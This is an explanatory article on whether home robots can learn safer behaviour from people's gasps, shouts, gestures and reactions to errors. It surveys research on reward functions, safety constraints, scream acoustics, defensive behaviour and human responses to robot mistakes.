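# Can Robots Learn Safe Behaviour from People's Spoken and Bodily Warnings?

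## What does it mean for a robot to learn from a warning?

Learning from human warnings is a research problem in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots share spaces and tasks. When a robot does something dangerous, people nearby shout, point, flinch or step back. Researchers ask whether a deployed robot, one in ordinary use after its initial training, can notice these reactions, work out what caused them and behave more safely afterwards. The question is most pressing in homes, where robots operate without a fence or a trained operator watching.

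Suppose a home robot is carrying a mug of hot coffee across a living room. Its route passes over an open laptop towards a small child. An adult gasps, says "careful, not there!" and points.

### Obeying and learning

If a robot is warned as it carries coffee towards a laptop and it stops, it has obeyed the warning. It has learned from the warning only if it also behaves differently on a later occasion. It might keep coffee away from the same laptop the next day. It might also keep a glass of juice away from a phone, or a pan of hot oil away from a child, though nobody has ever warned it about juice or oil. To test whether the robot has learned, someone could send it across the room again while the adult who warned it is out of the house, and see which way it goes.

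A robot can generalise a warning too narrowly or too broadly. If it is warned about carrying a mug over a laptop and applies the warning only to that mug and that laptop, it may still carry soup over the laptop. If it applies the warning to all drinks near all furniture, it will be safe but too restricted to be useful.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding distinction for robots in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. While a robot works, new observations can change its next action without changing its model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training changes the parameters, and so affects later decisions. A robot can also store a record in memory and reuse it later without retraining. Learning from a warning therefore does not require more training. A stored note that liquids must stay clear of the laptop is enough, provided the robot consults it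 on the next trip.

Obeying a warning safely is also harder than it looks. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a fixed robot arm had to stop while carrying water. With a controller that did not account for the liquid's motion, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that did, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The trial covered only one trajectory and tested the control of the arm, not its response to a human warning. But it suggests that a robot carrying coffee may spill it on the child if it freezes the instant it hears "careful!" Even if the robot abandons the delivery, it is still holding a hot mug that could burn someone.

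### Policy, reward function and safety constraint

A warning can change a robot in several places, and three technical terms name the main ones.

The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard definition, in which the policy gives the probability of taking each available action in each state of the world. In the living room, the state includes the positions of the mug, the laptop and the child, and the actions are small movements of the arm and wheels. The policy is often a neural network, so it may contain no line about laptops that anyone could find and edit.

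A reward function is a numerical score of how good each outcome is. A learning robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where rₜ is the reward at time step t and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Researchers often build the score from weighted features. *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023) gives a worked example very close to the one here, in which an arm moves a coffee cup across a table and one feature is distance from a laptop. If an expert corrects the demonstrations to pass further from the laptop, the weight on that feature rises. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports tests on a real arm with similar tasks, such as keeping a cup upright and not passing above a laptop. A simulated human who knew the right answer supplied the corrections in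 those tests, so they tested whether the robot could learn preferences, not how anyone reacts to danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for delivering the coffee, loses 1 for each second of travel, and loses 4 for passing over the laptop. The direct route takes 3 seconds and scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3. A detour takes 8 seconds and scores 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot goes over the laptop despite the penalty. If the adult's warning raises that penalty to 6, the direct route scores only 1 and the robot takes the detour. But this improvement is fragile, because it also depends on the time penalty. If somebody in a hurry doubles the time penalty, the direct route scores −2 and the detour −6, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop again, even though nobody has withdrawn the warning.

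A safety constraint is a limit that the robot must not cross, whatever it would gain. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical form, in which engineers define a set of unsafe physical states and the robot has to stay outside it. If "hot liquid above the laptop" belongs to that set, the robot must not carry coffee over the laptop, however much time that would save. But the robot then cannot deliver the coffee when the laptop blocks the only route, and if the system has drawn the boundary around the wrong object, the robot will still keep to that boundary.

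Tsai and colleagues also argue for keeping the safety requirement separate from the task because the requirement has to outlast it. The robot may discard what it remembers about a task once the task ends, but it must still avoid spilling hot drinks on people in its next job. Their position paper proposes this separation as a research programme and does not test it.

### Five steps from event to update

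Any system that learns from warnings has to get through five steps:

1. The event. The robot does something hazardous or is about to: the mug moves over the laptop towards the child.
2. The human reaction. Somebody sees this and responds. Had the adult been in the kitchen, there would be nothing to learn from.
3. Detection. Microphones and cameras pick up the gasp, the words and the outstretched arm, and software classifies them as a warning.
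4. Credit assignment. The robot works out which action or situation the warning refers to. "There" could mean the space above the laptop, the area near the child, or the whole side of the room.
5. The update. The system changes the policy, the reward function, a safety constraint or a stored memory, so that later behaviour differs.

Losses at each step compound. If people reacted to nine hazards in ten, and detection, credit assignment and the update each succeeded nine times in ten, independently of one another, the robot would learn the right thing from about two hazards in three. A robot that misses a gasp learns nothing from it, but one that attributes the gasp to the wrong action learns something false.

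Cui and colleagues list several reasons why detection and credit assignment are difficult. People react after a variable delay, and sometimes before the event, in anticipation. A smile can express satisfaction or frustration. Some facial movements last less than half a second. A person at home may also be reacting to something other than the robot, such as the television. The researchers' method trains a neural network on recordings of people watching a machine whose rewards they already know. The network learns to estimate reward from facial reactions, and its estimates can then guide learning in other tasks. The observers watched a simulated taxi and a can-sorting robot, and their pay depended on how well the machine did. The study therefore tested reactions to mistakes that reduced the observers' pay but put nobody in danger.

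### What counts as a signal, and what counts as an error

Corrective feedback is anything a person says or does in response to a robot's behaviour that indicates it should act differently. Explicit signals, such as "not there!" and the pointing arm, are ones people intend for the robot. Implicit signals, such as the gasp, are reactions that nobody means as a message. Cui and colleagues find implicit signals attractive because people produce them anyway and need not stop to teach. They also expect these signals to carry less information in a given time than deliberate teaching does, and to be harder to interpret. The coffee example supports both points. The gasp probably comes first, but nothing in it indicates whether the laptop or the child provoked it.

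A single warning can combine intended and unintended signals. An adult who says "careful" chooses the word for the robot's benefit, but fear may sharpen the adult's voice without the adult intending it.

The other distinction is between unsafe events and robot errors. An unsafe event is something the robot does, or is about to do, that could injure a person or cause serious damage. A robot error is an action that departs from what the person expected or asked for, whether or not it is dangerous. Bringing tea instead of coffee is a harmless error. An unsafe event that isn't an error is more troubling. For example, a robot told to give a one-year-old some fruit might hand over a whole blueberry, a choking hazard that Sinha and colleagues use as an example. If the person who gave the order doesn't know of the risk, the robot has done what that person expected, so no one reacts with alarm.

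Even without danger, people disagree about what an error is. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) points out that whether an action looks like a mistake depends on the task and the person's expectations. Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, therefore labelled errors twice, once against the system's design and once by whether the user tried to interrupt and correct the robot. In nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, they counted 414 errors by the design standard and 224 by the user standard, so people did not react to every failure. These errors were conversational lapses, such as talking over the user or not answering, and detecting them well does not show that a system would catch a parent's gasp.

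### Why designers cannot list every hazard

Robots need warnings mainly because designers cannot write down every danger beforehand. They can come close with walls, which appear on a floor plan and do not move. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts walls with coffee spills, fragile objects and expensive rugs. Its system turns spoken descriptions of such hazards into safety constraints. A robot that maps a room by its shape treats a rug as more floor, but the rug matters because of its worth to its owner. Likewise, the room's shape does not show that a family wants the robot to stay out of the exercise corner while someone is using it. *From Words to Safety* (2025) concerns limits of this type, which change with the situation and the user.

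Combinations of objects make the list of constraints even longer. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot pulls the pitcher off the table without touching it. A robot may carry an empty cup over electronics, but not a full one. Sinha and colleagues add a blanket left on a space heater and peanuts served to someone allergic to them, and conclude that listing all such common-sense constraints is infeasible.

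A robot may not need a list, since large AI models trained on text and images already contain a good deal of common sense. Tsai and colleagues cite physical experiments in which a safety filter restricted a robot arm differently when it held a cup of water than when it held a dry sponge, without anyone warning it. They also cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce correct boundaries. A bystander could often point out such mistakes. The case for learning after deployment is therefore weakest for facts that hold in every house, such as that coffee ruins laptops, and strongest for things only the household knows, such as which rug matters or where the child likes to sit.

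*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), which also uses the hazard of liquid near electronics, identifies two open problems for robots that store constraints for reuse: how to choose which constraints apply to the current task, and how to update the store as new situations arise. Sinha and colleagues consider memory critical to keeping robots from repeating their mistakes, but leave open what form it should take.

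### SECURE: spoken warnings as a research aim

Spoken warnings to robots became a research aim in their own right in the 2010s, in a European training network called SECURE ("Safety Enables Cooperation in Uncertain Robotic Environments"). The computer scientist Stefan Wermter coordinated it at the University of Hamburg. Hummel (2015) announced the project that September in *Safer Service Robots*, with plans to take on at least 12 doctoral students, and Universität Hamburg's *Greater safety for robotic assistants* (2015) put the funding at 3.1 million euros. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, first describes the industrial robots of the day, most of which were pre-programmed and confined to safety zones. The founders envisioned robots that would live with people and learn from them.

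Much of the network's research concerned hardware and motion control, but several doctoral projects dealt with parts of the coffee scene. In SECURE's *Prosodic feature recognition for threat detection*, Egor Lakomkin worked on prosody, the pitch, loudness, rhythm and tone of speech. A robot that heard alarm in a voice was meant to avoid the threat, or to proceed more carefully if it could not yet identify one. Chandrakant Bothe's SECURE project was about learning the concepts of safe and unsafe from dialogue. In SECURE's *Exploiting social cues for safe human-robot interaction in home environments*, Mohammad Thabet studied pointing, gaze and words such as "this" and "that".

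According to the SECURE network's *Competence Area "Interaction"*, a robot should monitor people's social behaviour, modify its own actions and "ultimately learn to avoid unsafe interactions". Mohammad Ali Zamani's doctoral project, which aimed to turn human warnings into a signal that updates the robot's policy, came closest to this. In 2018, *Language-modulated Actions for Safer Human-Robot Interaction using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Zamani, Magg and colleagues, described a system that learned to decide when it had heard enough of an utterance to judge the speaker's emotion. This cut the delay by about half at the same accuracy on recordings from a humanoid robot in their laboratory. Apart from a preliminary experiment on marking out an arm's workspace by voice, the work on warnings had therefore advanced only towards stopping sooner, and the system was tested on emotion in speech,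 with no unsafe event. Learning from experience to avoid behaviour that had drawn a warning was still future work.

The SECURE project ended in 2019 with 40 peer-reviewed articles. Its final summary on CORDIS, *Safety Enables Cooperation in Uncertain Robotic Environments*, reports that emotional cues improved robots' recognition of unsafe situations. The summary does not describe a robot that learned from a person's warning to avoid the same danger later.

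## How do people signal danger with voice and body?

A danger signal can convey urgency (how soon something has to change), content (what is wrong, or what to do instead) and direction (where the hazard is). In the living room, the adult's gasp conveys urgency and little else. "Careful, not there!" adds some content, and the pointing arm gives a direction. Urgency alone may be enough to make a robot stop, but the robot also needs content and direction to learn something it can use the next day.

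Most research on these signals comes from psychology and acoustics and involves no robots. It also rarely involves real danger, because researchers cannot ethically put people at risk.

### Screams

A scream warns of urgent danger without identifying it, according to *Rough is salient* (Arnal and Gonçalves, 2025), a review of research on alarm calls. A person who screams forces air through the vocal folds so fast that they vibrate irregularly. The loudness of the voice then fluctuates 30 to 150 times a second, which listeners hear as a harsh texture that researchers call roughness. In ordinary speech, loudness fluctuates much more slowly.

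Arnal and colleagues (2015), in *Human Screams Occupy a Privileged Niche in the Communication Soundscape*, identified this band as what sets screams apart. According to Pacific Standard's *What Makes a Scream a Scream?*, they recorded 19 people speaking and screaming either a single vowel or a short plea for help. To measure roughness, the researchers started with a spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. They then applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform to it, which shows how quickly that energy rises and falls. Screams had more power in the 30–150 Hz band than speech or singing, and artificial alarms had more than musical instruments. The researchers argue that ordinary speech has to stay out of this band because it would otherwise cause false alarms.

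Roughness also changes how listeners respond. People found rougher sounds more unpleasant, and brain scans showed activity in deep structures that help to appraise danger quickly. In a later experiment that Arnal and Gonçalves describe, listeners rated trains of clicks at rates from 10 to 250 per second, and their aversion peaked at 40 per second. People were also quicker and more accurate at judging where a rough voice came from, but the screamer may be some way from the hazard. If the adult screams from the doorway, a robot that locates the sound perfectly will turn towards the adult and away from the child and the laptop. Human bystanders have a similar difficulty, since, as *Roughness perception* points out, they often know nothing else about the caller's situation.

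Roughness is weaker evidence of danger than the 2015 results alone might suggest. The people in those recordings screamed on request and were safe. In *The emotional canvas of human screams*, Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2021) asked listeners to rate 30 screams from varied contexts for six emotions. The listeners heard different emotions in different screams, including happiness, surprise, fear, anger and pain. Arnal and Gonçalves accept that joyful screams are also rough, but leave them out of their review. *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls* found that listeners told non-alarm screams apart more efficiently than alarm screams, which fits poorly with the view that human hearing gives alarm screams priority. In a house with small children, many screams may well come from play.

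Screams are also rare. They strain the throat and distress people nearby, so adults mostly keep them for emergencies. A robot that reacted only to screams would miss the many milder warnings that people give in words.

### Warning words and tone of voice

Listeners judge the urgency of a spoken warning from its words and prosody. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues asked people to rate warning words spoken in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles. The ratings differed significantly between the styles.

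Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017), in *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, ran a much larger test of messages asking a driver to take back control from a self-driving car. Online, 2,669 people from 95 countries each rated ten of 140 synthetic recordings on a five-point scale. Faster speech sounded more urgent. Among 14 phrasings, "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" sounded the most urgent and "Could you please take over?" the least. More urgent phrasings tended to sound less pleasant (a correlation of −0.72 across the phrasings, on a scale from −1 to 1). A person who is polite to a robot may therefore sound less worried than they are.

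The same data suggest that urgent speech may be harder to understand. One of the six synthetic voices imitated a man shouting from a distance. Listeners gave it the highest average urgency rating, 3.34 out of 5, but also found it the hardest to understand. The recording was much quieter than the others, which may explain why it was hard to understand. But a shout from across a real living room would also reach the robot's microphone faintly.

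Both studies concern warnings that machines give to people, so neither tested an unsafe event or a robot error. They show how listeners interpret prosody, but not how a frightened person would speak to a robot.

### Saying "no" to infants and to a robot

People are used to warning babies, who understand few words. *Approval and disapproval* (1993) describes five experiments in which 120 five-month-old infants heard approving and prohibiting voices in English, nonsense English, German, Italian and Japanese. When the speech was in the style adults use with babies, the infants' facial expressions differed slightly between approval and prohibition in every language except Japanese. The infants could not have known the German or Italian words, so they must have been responding to the tone. However, they did not consistently look longer towards either kind of voice.

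At home, parents change how they stop a child depending on what the child is doing. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, observed 26 families for two and a half hours at a time, when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. Mothers used direct commands and physical restraint most when the child hurt someone else. When the child was endangering itself, such as by heading for a staircase, or making a mess, they were more likely to distract, comfort or compromise. So a more forceful reaction does not always mean a greater physical danger. One likely reason is that a mother can often see a fall coming and step in early, whereas a toddler can hit a sibling at any moment.

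Dahl's method also shows that an onlooker may grasp little of a warning's content. The observer was in the room during each visit and had a video of it, but still phoned the mother afterwards about any intervention whose reason was unclear. These were typically 30–40% of all interventions. A household robot would have to interpret the same kind of scene without a later explanation.

Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, studied how people forbid a robot to do something. Ten participants sat across a table from iCub, a child-sized humanoid, and taught it the names of shapes printed on cardboard boxes. The researchers asked them to imagine a two-year-old. Each participant had five sessions of about five minutes. In the first three, coloured dots marked two or three of the five boxes as forbidden, and participants had to keep the robot from touching them.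 The researchers showed them how to push its arm back safely. The boxes were harmless, so the experiment dealt with a robot error, breaking a rule, rather than an unsafe event.

The participants produced 946 utterances containing a negative word, and 200 of these were prohibitions such as "No, you can't touch that". In another 65, they stated a general rule, for example that the robot could not have a certain box, whether or not it was reaching for it. The difference matters for a robot that has to learn, because a general rule already covers future actions.

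Software identified the stressed word in each utterance by multiplying each word's normalised maximum pitch, maximum energy and duration. The stressed word was negative in 61% of prohibitions, a higher rate than in the other common types of negative utterance. The rate varied widely between participants. One stressed the negative word in 89% of prohibitions and another in 14%, though the second uttered only seven prohibitions.

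Participants' physical responses were less predictable than their spoken ones. In 46% of cases they voiced a prohibition without restraining the robot's arm, in 12% they spoke before restraining it, and in only 18% they spoke while restraining it. Many just held the forbidden box out of reach, perhaps because they were reluctant to touch the robot.

This undermined what the robot learned. The software processed speech only after each session, linking each stressed word to the robot's recorded state when the word was spoken, including a number representing its mood. A push on the arm made that number negative, but a box held out of reach did not, so the software often stored "no" with the positive mood of a robot reaching for a toy. Judges found only about 30% of the robot's later uses of negative words appropriate, compared with 65–70% in a similar experiment without forbidden boxes. The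 judges agreed only modestly, so the exact figures are uncertain. The timing still makes the cause fairly clear, because the designers had expected words and restraint to occur together, and they usually did not.

### Attack, flight and freezing

When a threat is physical, people may react with the whole body before they say anything. In *Human defensive behaviors to threat scenarios*, Blanchard, Hynd and colleagues (2001) asked whether these reactions follow the same pattern as those of rats and mice. They gave 160 students 12 written scenarios involving a threatening person and asked them to choose their main response to each. The scenarios varied in how dangerous, close and ambiguous the threat was, and in whether the reader could escape or hide.

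*Exploring the Structure of Human Defensive Responses from Judgments of Threat Scenarios* (Harrison, Ahn and Adolphs, 2015) reproduces correlations between features of a threat and how students chose to respond. The easier it was to escape, the fewer students chose to attack (−0.76 for men and −0.65 for women). They also chose to attack less often when the threat was further away (−0.59 and −0.64), and chose to investigate more often when it was more ambiguous (0.89 and 0.86). Surprisingly, the choice to flee was barely correlated with how easy it was to escape (0.10 and 0.04).

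Harrison and colleagues repeated the exercise online with 85 adults and added natural disasters and dangerous animals. For these threats, flight did rise steeply with the chance of escape (0.81). The researchers suggest that people prioritise escape when they cannot communicate with or influence the source of the danger. People may disagree about whether they can influence a robot. Someone who believes it will respond to a shout may stay and shout, but someone who doesn't may just leave the room, which gives the robot much less to learn from.

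In the 2001 study, women often chose to yell, scream or call for help, while men rarely did. When Blanchard and colleagues counted screaming and attacking together, women's and men's answers correlated almost perfectly across the scenarios (0.96). A robot that listened only for screams might therefore miss many men's reactions to the same threat.

All these answers are predictions about imaginary events, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions may partly reflect what people have learned they ought to do. Some physical measurements are consistent with the answers, however. *Translating dynamic defense patterns from rodents to people*, a review, describes experiments that measured how much people's bodies swayed as they looked at threatening photographs. They swayed less when a gun in the picture pointed at them, which the review interprets as freezing. When the gun pointed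 away, they swayed more from side to side, which the review interprets as the beginning of flight. Freezing may be hard for a robot to recognise as a warning, because from across the room a person rigid with fear may look much like one standing calmly.

### Imagined reactions to dangerous robots

Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018) applied this research to robots in *Fight-or-Flight*. They wanted a less drastic alternative to the industrial kill switch, which disables a machine entirely. If a robot could recognise a person's instinctive defensive reaction, it might correct itself and continue its task.

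Five people with experience in interaction design heard descriptions of unsafe behaviour by four robots: a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a small humanoid called NAO, a large humanoid called Baxter and a self-driving car. The participants said how they would respond if each robot could hurt them. They then used sketches, acting and office stationery to design ways to tell the robot they were concerned.

Their answers depended on the robot's form and how fast it approached. They were willing to kick the Roomba, and one said, "I don't feel bad about kicking it if it is endangering me". They suggested tapping the NAO and wanted the Baxter to respond to screams and panicked phrases. Nobody wanted to touch the car. They would wait for it to pass or hurry across the road, and they proposed gestures or changes of posture as signals. The researchers match kicking to attack, hurrying away to flight, and screaming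 to a vocal expression of fear.

This was a design exercise, so the researchers did not observe anyone in danger. The participants were both predicting their own reactions and inventing an interface, so some of their proposals may be good design ideas that no frightened person would think of. Mahadevan and colleagues say that researchers must first check whether people behave this way. The kick is still instructive because robots usually treat contact with a person as something to avoid, while here the person seeks contact to send a message.

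### Ten seconds before an emergency stop

In *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) provide a second-by-second record of people reacting to a real unsafe event. They ran workshops in which professional dancers with disabilities improvised with two robot arms. One dancer moved an arm by hand and the other arm copied it, and the team could also record and replay movements. Each arm had a team member standing ready at an emergency stop button.

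During a test on 6 February 2024, the team mistakenly replayed a recording from one arm on the other. The arms looked identical, but their surroundings differed, and one stood in a tighter space beside raised seating. A dancer was resting there on cushions, with prostheses removed. The researchers' transcript of the video runs as follows:

- 0 seconds: The dancer leans back and watches the arm. The button operator watches it too, with her hand over the button.
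- 12 seconds: The arm moves lower. The operator shifts her gaze to follow its tip, and the person running the software looks up from the console.
- 20 seconds: The dancer draws both arms inwards and glances at the operator. The software controller makes a concerned noise and stands up.
- 27 seconds: The arm reaches its highest point, changes direction and moves quickly towards the dancer's legs.
- 29 seconds: It comes close to the dancer's left thigh. The operator presses the button, and the arm stops with a loud clunk.

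People spoke only after the stop. Someone watching said "ooh", the operator said "sorry", and another onlooker remarked on how close it had been. The researchers report about ten seconds of glances, movements and noises before the stop.

These signals conveyed growing urgency and some direction, since several people were looking at the arm, but they had no explicit content. The dancer glanced at the operator, the one person who could be expected to stop the machine. Nobody tried to signal to the arm, which could not notice. A robot that watches people may have to pick up warnings they address to one another.

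The people in the room also differed in how alarmed they were. The second dancer and that dancer's button operator looked over briefly and seemed unconcerned, while their own robot kept moving. In the discussion afterwards, one participant said that each person would have a different stopping point. The operator said she had worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the session, and then about whether she had pressed the button properly.

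Another episode from the same workshop shows how easily these signals could mislead a robot. A dancer deliberately turned away from a moving arm, and it touched the dancer's back. The operator grimaced and tensed her shoulders, but she did not press the button because she judged that the dancer was taking the risk on purpose. A robot that stopped whenever someone looked worried would have ended the improvisation, which both dancers later called especially rewarding.

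One incident is not enough to establish how reliable these cues are. Benford and colleagues chose it as an illustration and interpreted the glances knowing how the episode ended. They did not count how often people in the workshops glanced at each other or shifted in their seats when nothing was wrong. They suggest that robots might learn to recognise these cues, but did not build or test one that does.

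### Spontaneous signals and agreed codes

The emergency button is a different kind of signal, an agreed code with one meaning that everyone involved has learned beforehand. Construction sites also use gestures as agreed codes. Under US Occupational Safety and Health Administration crane rules, the operator must obey a stop or emergency stop signal no matter who gives it, and anyone who notices a safety problem must give one to alert the operator or the designated signaller. To signal stop, a person extends one arm to the side, palm down, and swings it back and forth. The emergency stop signal is the same motion with both arms.

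Anyone, even a passing electrician, may signal a crane operator to stop, but normally only one person at a time may direct the crane. The operator does not need to know what the electrician saw, or whether the electrician is right, before stopping. This works because the stop signal includes no description of the danger and no direction.

A household robot could follow the same principle and accept "stop" or a raised palm from a guest as readily as from its owner. It would then know to stop immediately, though it would need to do so carefully if it were holding hot coffee, but it would not know what to avoid in future. On a building site, people can discuss the problem once the load is still. If someone waved an arm in the living room, the robot would still have to find out whether the problem was the laptop, the child or the rug.

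Codes also depend on people remembering to use them. Förster and colleagues showed every participant how to push the robot's arm back, yet they often did something else, even though they were calm and the boxes were harmless. In the dance studio, the operator had only one task and her hand was already over the button, but the researchers still concluded that people need to practise pressing it. Visitors and small children will have had no training. They will gasp, shout or back away, in ways that depend on the person, the robot and the distance to the door.

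## How do people react when a robot makes a mistake?

Researchers have often recorded how people react to a robot's mistakes, but seldom how they react to a dangerous robot. Participants have watched robots drop boxes, put laundry in the wrong basket and brew coffee without a capsule. The recordings show which signals people give without any training, how soon they give them and how the signals change as errors accumulate. These errors were not dangerous, so the recordings do not show what fear would add. Only one of the experiments below involved an apparent threat to participants, when the robot threw a foam potato.

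### What people say and do

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot" as it sorted twelve items of clothing into four baskets. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot, called Laundrobot. The actor made no deliberate errors with 16 of the participants. With the other 26, the actor made planned errors on six of the twelve items, most often by dropping the clothes in the wrong basket. Half of these 26 had to correct the errors themselves, and the other half had Laundrobot's help.

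Many participants treated an error as a chance to teach. They spoke noticeably louder, repeated the instruction in more detail or explained what had gone wrong. When the actor threw a garment at one participant, that person laughed and said, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". People also pointed more when there were errors. On average, each participant pointed with a still finger about 10 times in the error-free condition, 20 times when they had to fix the errors themselves and 14 times when Laundrobot helped. Errors therefore led people to give more of the spoken detail and pointing that a robot needs to learn, although part of the increase may reflect the extra instructions that a failed item required.

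Other participants blamed themselves. They said "sorry" 31 times over items that went wrong and 15 times over items that did not, and some doubted their own instructions. Some of this politeness may have been for the actor's sake, since anyone could see that Laundrobot was a person. A few people stopped instructing and took over. One said, "I tell you what I'll pick it up for you!" Taking over solves the immediate problem, but it gives the robot no description of what it did wrong.

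Some reactions came early enough to count as warnings. One participant noticed that Laundrobot was about to drop the seventh item in the wrong basket and said, "No, not that one". This rules out one basket without identifying the right one, just as "careful, not there!" only rules out one route across the living room.

People also react to errors by real robots, even when they are free to ignore them. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present while people used it. They programmed the robot to make occasional errors, such as not putting a cup under the machine, and it also made unplanned ones, such as dropping a capsule on the floor. In 39 interactions with 49 people, the robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to 42 of them. These errors spoiled or delayed a drink,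 and the study did not set out to test reactions to danger.

The researchers recorded what people did after errors and what they did during the rest of the interaction:

| Signal | After errors (% of 43 errors) | Outside errors (% of 39 interactions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44 | 0 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
| Gesturing with the hands | 30 | 38 |
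| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Talking to the robot | 14 | 10 |
| Walking away | 7 | 10 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because an average interaction lasted more than five minutes and an average initial reaction less than ten seconds. People therefore had far more time to smile or look away outside errors. Even with that extra time, nobody grimaced, froze or helped the robot except after an error, as the zeros in the right-hand column show. Smiling and laughing were about equally common in both columns, so neither is strong evidence of an error by itself.

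People spoke to the robot after only 14% of errors, and more often spoke to each other. When people froze, only the coffee was at risk, so they may just have been waiting to see what the robot would do.

After 44% of errors, people tried to fix the problem themselves, for example by fetching a cup for the robot. In the hallway, a camera system paused the robot's arm whenever it detected a hand in the workspace. In a real emergency, trying to help a robot without that protection could bring someone closer to the hazard.

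Some people also objected to things the robot did on purpose. It used two cups for each drink so that the full cup would not be too hot to hold, but some customers thought this was a mistake. If the robot learned from their reactions to use a single cup, it would match their expectations better but be less safe.

### How quickly people react

In the hallway, people took an average of 18.81 seconds to react to an error. The standard deviation was nearly twice that, at 36.56 seconds, which suggests that many people reacted fairly quickly and a few took a minute or more.

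People react much faster in the laboratory. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, had 23 people show a robot arm how to unpack boxes of pasta, and then made the arm drop one. On average, people's faces changed within half a second. The laboratory study timed reactions from when the person coding the video was certain that an error was under way, and the hallway study timed them from when a participant could first have noticed one. That difference is slight, and distraction probably explains more of the gap. The laboratory participants had little to do but watch, whereas people used their phones in 38% of the hallway interactions.

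A warning that comes 18 seconds late can't stop a mug on its way towards a child. People would probably react faster to an arm that swings at someone than to a missing capsule, which they may not notice until plain hot water comes out. But a parent looking at a phone could miss the start of either mistake.

Late reactions tended to be clearer. The robot did not immediately recover from 22 of its errors, and 14 of these drew further reactions as the consequences became apparent. In nine of the 14, the later reactions were more explicit. One person who saw a capsule fall first said "Oh no", then pointed out that the machine could not brew coffee without it. With a spilled drink or a burn, however, the harm may be done before anyone explains the problem.

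### Groups and people on their own

People in groups said far more about the robot's errors than people on their own, though mostly to each other. Stiber and colleagues noted whether anyone said something about an error beyond the fact that it had happened, such as one group member's remark that the robot had "just bonked a camera". In groups, someone did so for 22 of 23 errors, while people on their own did so for only 3 of 20.

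Groups also produced 2.81 sentences a minute that offered information about the robot or its task, against 0.20 for people on their own. Another 4.18 sentences a minute had nothing to do with either, against 0.10. A robot would therefore have to discard about three sentences from a group for every two useful ones. In a busy family kitchen, it would have to pick out the warning from the conversation, while with someone who lives alone it might have only a grimace to go on.

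### Reactions to repeated errors

People tended to react less strongly to Laundrobot's errors as the errors accumulated. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor at the first error, but by the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues describe this as a common pattern and suggest that people had accepted the errors or resigned themselves to them. However, the researchers did not measure the strength of reactions, and some participants reacted more strongly as the errors continued, raising their voices.

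The hallway study also found that people reacted to repeated errors in different ways. The robot made more than one error in 13 interactions. In six of these, people lost interest and, for instance, looked at a phone or walked off. In nine, they physically helped the robot, so at least two interactions included both reactions. In seven, their comments became more negative.

Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, asked people how they felt after each of several robot failures. The robot was a modified crash cart, the trolley on which hospitals keep emergency drugs and equipment, and it used speech and lights to guide people to the right drawer. The 41 participants, 12 of them healthcare workers, believed that the robot was autonomous, but a person standing beside it controlled it, a method called Wizard of Oz. In most trials the robot failed by giving an incomplete instruction,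 pausing for three seconds, indicating the wrong drawer or saying that it had not understood.

In the first trial, 45% of participants reported confusion as their main emotion. Confusion became less common in later trials, while frustration increased and peaked at 28% in the fourth. Surprise was the main emotion in 11 of 36 successful trials but only 8 of 153 failed ones. Many participants had apparently come to expect failure by the time the robot succeeded. Some returning customers of the coffee robot reacted similarly, and one said "oh it worked this time". If a robot treated every look of surprise as a sign of error, it might learn to avoid correct behaviour.

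The healthcare workers took part in hospital corridors with no patient to treat, and the cart never hit anyone or went the wrong way, so the study did not test how people react to danger. Stress or pressure was the main emotion in only 5 of 189 trials. In a real resuscitation, directing a nurse to the wrong drawer could be unsafe, and the nurse might react quite differently.

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) describes the reasons people's teaching varies as under-explored and proposes robot errors as one of them. Fading reactions can mislead a robot that learns from warnings. A family may gasp the first time the robot carries coffee over the laptop and say nothing the twentieth time. The laptop is in as much danger as before, but a system that measures its progress by people's reactions would wrongly record an improvement. None of these studies tested whether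 people also get used to a robot that could hurt them.

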